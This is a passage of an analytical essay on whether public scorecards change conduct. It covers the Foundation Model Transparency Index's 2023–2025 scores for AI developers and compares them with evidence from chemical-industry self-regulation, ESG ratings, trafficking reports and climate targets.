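The best evidence on AI comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model on which others can build products. The Index measures openness rather than safety, and gives a developer one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it meets. The indicators cover what the developer discloses, from the sources of its training data to how it enforces its usage rules.

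*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to encourage developers to share more, as well as to measure their transparency. Rishi Bommasani, who later helped score the White House commitments, hoped that comparing companies with their competitors would motivate them, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

| Round | Developers scored | Who gathered the evidence | Indicators | Average | Highest |
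|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The developers, in reports to the researchers | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven developers; the researchers for the other six | 55 new, 36 reworked, 9 unchanged | 41 | 95 |

The averages come from three different tests. In 2024 the researchers kept the indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. Of the 19 developers contacted, 14 did so (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). The reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the 21-point rise (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Several developers revealed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used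 for training. Others explained how they enforced their usage policies, or stated that they had not used human workers to create training data. New information accounted for roughly half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

The developers' reports are the clearest evidence that a tracker changed what AI companies did. The developers wrote them because the researchers asked, and 14 companies would probably not otherwise have answered the same 100 questions within a few months. The request changed what the companies disclosed, but the reports do not show that any of them trained, tested or released a model differently.

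### The fall in 2025

The third round went less well. The researchers contacted 23 developers and only seven sent reports. One that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers that year (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six developers that had not sent one, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

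They also made the test harder. In earlier rounds, for example, a developer could get a point for describing its language model as capable of "text generation".

Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has fallen back to its 2023 level. That is true of the overall average, but less so of the six developers that the researchers have scored every time:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
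| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

These six still scored about seven points above their 2023 average, on a harder test. The overall average fell further because four new developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. The average for the nine developers in both of the last two rounds fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Among those nine, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other seven lost nearly 15 points each on average.

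The new indicators don't explain all of the decline, because companies also stopped disclosing some things they had disclosed a year earlier. In 2025, AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data and OpenAI no longer named its cloud provider. Anthropic's entry lists the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, such as the risk that competitors could work out its methods from its computing figures.

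The researchers' requests still had some effect. After the researchers sent developers their provisional scores, the developers corrected, clarified or added information on 18.9 indicators on average, which raised their scores by almost 10 points. Part of that gain will have come from facts the researchers had overlooked, not from new disclosures.

Developers that wrote their own reports also scored about twice as high as those that did not. This could be because more open companies are more willing to take part, so Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. A request to report could not affect these indicators. The self-reporting developers met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others 3.5. The self-reporting developers were therefore more open to begin with, but this gap was much narrower than the overall one,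 so the request probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

One of the Index team's claims about its influence looks too strong. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 developers disclosed how they protect model weights from theft, whereas the study of the White House commitments had found no such disclosure from 11 of 16 companies. They attribute the improvement to new disclosures that the Index prompted. But only six companies appear in both studies, and the indicators were different, so the two figures don't measure a change. The claims that the Index gets results also come from the people who run it, which is another reason for caution.

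World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* provides a second repeated measure, covering 200 technology companies. Nine of them published ethical AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. A total of 77 had such principles by 2025, but none could show that it had comprehensively assessed how its AI systems affect human rights. Some companies without principles had persistently ignored investors who asked about their AI practices. The companies that found it easy to publish principles had probably done so already, so the slowdown does not show that the tracking failed.

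No published study appears to compare AI developers that a tracker covers with similar ones it leaves out. The Index gave Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI their first scores in 2025 without their asking, so researchers could compare their later disclosures with those of developers that still have no score.

### A chemical industry pledge without outside checks

Other fields have had more time and better data. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the closest parallel to a voluntary AI accord. The US chemical manufacturers' trade association created it in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling after disasters such as the 1984 Bhopal leak in India. Members accepted more than 100 management practices but set their own targets. Each year they assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which did not require outside verification and had never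 expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals each year. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

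Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. In the simplest analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that members improved no faster. After 1990, the rate of improvement rose among non-members but not among members. Meanwhile, the industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress since joining.

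Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that such programmes struggle partly because the harm from failure falls on the whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others.

The study tested a promise that no outsider checked, so it is not evidence against trackers. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as the press and campaign groups. Their research was possible only because the law had made every plant publish its emissions, and they warned that such research would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent of that emissions inventory.

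Their findings may have had some influence. In a 2002 reply in the Duke Chronicle, the industry said it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report had credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

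### Firms that did not ask for a rating

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) has the strongest design in this literature. It studies what firms did after a bad rating, using an expansion in coverage by KLD Research & Analytics, an American agency that rated companies' social and environmental conduct for investors. The expansion gave hundreds of firms an environmental rating they hadn't asked for, so the results can't simply reflect which firms volunteer.

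An earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covered more than 650 firms. Firms that began with a poor rating later improved their environmental performance more than other firms, and the largest improvements came from those that could improve cheaply. Boston College's summary of the research, *How firms respond to being rated*, reports that firms in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve.

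Poor performers often improve after a bad year whether or not anyone is tracking them. King and Lenox saw this in their own data, and noted that a plant with an accidental release one year will usually look better the next. KLD's expansion does not remove that problem by itself. The finding about cheap improvements is easier to trust, because it comes from comparing firms that all had poor ratings.

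A good rating can make behaviour worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which firms that were rated favourably later reduced their social performance. BYU Marriott (2022) reports, apparently from the same research, that in a sample of 379 firms, those with high marks for philanthropy then cut their charitable giving by about 25%. Corporate giving was controversial at the time, so these firms might not have welcomed the praise. An AI developer whose investors want speed could similarly find a high safety grade awkward.

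### States that the United States ranked

Governments respond to ratings as well. Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report on human trafficking that places countries in three tiers, and in 2004 it added a watch list between the bottom two. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons studied whether countries that appeared in the report were quicker to make trafficking a crime.

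They used data from 2000 to 2011 and estimated how likely a country that had not yet passed such a law was to pass one in a given year. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so as those outside it. If an unlisted country had a 3% chance in a particular year, a listed one would therefore have had about 11%. The effect also depended on the rating:

| Rating | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year, compared with unlisted countries |
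|---|---|
| Tier 1 (best) | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times (weak statistical evidence) |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 (worst) | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

A country's likelihood of passing a law had doubled by the third year after it first fell to the watch list or below. Tier 1 countries also responded, perhaps to keep their status.

Kelley and Simmons checked whether the United States had picked countries that were already about to act. Whether a country entered the report depended mostly on how much information was available and how serious its trafficking problem was, not on its trade with the United States or the aid it received. Shamed countries tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made a new law less likely. Kelley and Simmons do not claim to have proved causation, and Good Authority repeats this caution.

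Passing a law is also a limited measure of change, because a government may not enforce it. The rater was the world's most powerful state, and since 2004 it has been able to tie aid to the ratings, although it has rarely imposed sanctions. The nonprofits and academics who track AI commitments have no such power, so a similar scorecard from them would probably have a smaller effect.

### Election pledges and climate targets

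In a 2017 article, the political scientist Robert Thomson and his co-authors followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their pledges, and those that governed alone did best. The researchers attribute the differences to how far a party had to share power. They did not compare pledges that had a public tracker with pledges that had none, so the high rate of kept pledges is not evidence that tracking works. It does make Labour's stalled AI bill look unusual, since Labour governs alone.

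Climate targets are closer to AI commitments, because companies set them voluntarily and the deadline is often years away. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020 in a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. Of these companies, 9% missed their target and another 31% stopped reporting on it. Announcing a target had brought companies better press coverage and environmental scores, but missing one led to no significant reaction from the press or investors.

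Researchers could find the missed targets, so the information was available, but nobody had a reason to look for it when the deadline came. A tracker for AI commitments can make missed targets less likely to go unnoticed by publishing an entry on the day of each deadline, including for companies that have stopped giving updates.

### Which conditions hold for AI

In these studies, public tracking made the most difference where the rated body had rivals, where somebody with influence used the rating, and where improvement cost little. The few AI developers at the frontier certainly have rivals, and the same names appear side by side in every scorecard. In the 2025 Index, all five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum placed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low place but have little reason to seek a high one. If that is right, a ranking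 helps to prevent the worst conduct but does less to encourage the best. Even the worst conduct is not always prevented, since xAI came joint last with 14 points.

It is less clear whether anyone uses the scores. Business customers have some reason to, because a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. Someone using a free chatbot can do little with a list of training data sources. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, so selling to businesses is not enough by itself to produce a high score.

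Legislators have been a more promising audience for trackers. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 Index contributed to the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. If so, the Index may have had its largest effect on companies that never submitted a report. A tracker's dated copies of a safety framework could also help California's attorney general enforce SB 53 by showing which version was in effect.

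The commitments differ most in how hard they are to keep. Publishing a document is easy, and in the 2025 scores developers met 69% of the indicators on usage policies and on how they release models. They met only 15% of those on the properties of their training data, where disclosure could expose them to copyright lawsuits. Securing model weights against a hostile state, or delaying a flagship model while competitors release theirs, is much harder. On this evidence, public tracking will probably get companies to publish a safety framework or a model report, perhaps late, but there is little reason to think that tracking alone would make a company pause.

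### Working to the score

Once a score matters, companies have a reason to improve the score instead of the conduct it is meant to measure. The Index shows a mild version of this problem. In 2025 the researchers gave developers sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the format of the samples. This made the answers easier to compare, as the researchers intended, but some of IBM's lead may reflect how carefully it filled in the form.

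Kelley studied thousands of diplomatic cables and found that some countries had hired public relations firms to improve their image on trafficking. Heritage Foundation's *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* cites a Reuters report that senior US diplomats had disputed or overruled the recommended rankings of at least 17 countries.

Firms can also advertise good ratings, which may deserve less trust than bad ones. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that firms with more environmental "concerns" in KLD's ratings later had slightly more pollution and more violations. The "strengths" KLD listed predicted neither.

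IBM already markets its Granite models to businesses on trust and safety, and could fairly quote its 95 points. But the points are awarded for disclosure, and a customer could easily mistake them for a rating of the models' safety. King and Lenox described a similar danger in scheme membership, which can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless firms look alike.

Companies can also choose which scorecard to cite. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The difference is legitimate because the first grades written policies and the second covers a wider range of safety work, but Meta could still truthfully advertise that it had outscored Google DeepMind.

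Changing the indicators makes it harder for developers to tailor their behaviour to the score, but it also means that scores from different years can't be compared. The AI Safety Index has a similar problem, since its reviewers weight the indicators as they see fit. A tracker could keep a fixed core of questions and change the rest. The Transparency Index has in effect done this, but it has kept only nine indicators unchanged, too few to show whether developers as a group have become more open.
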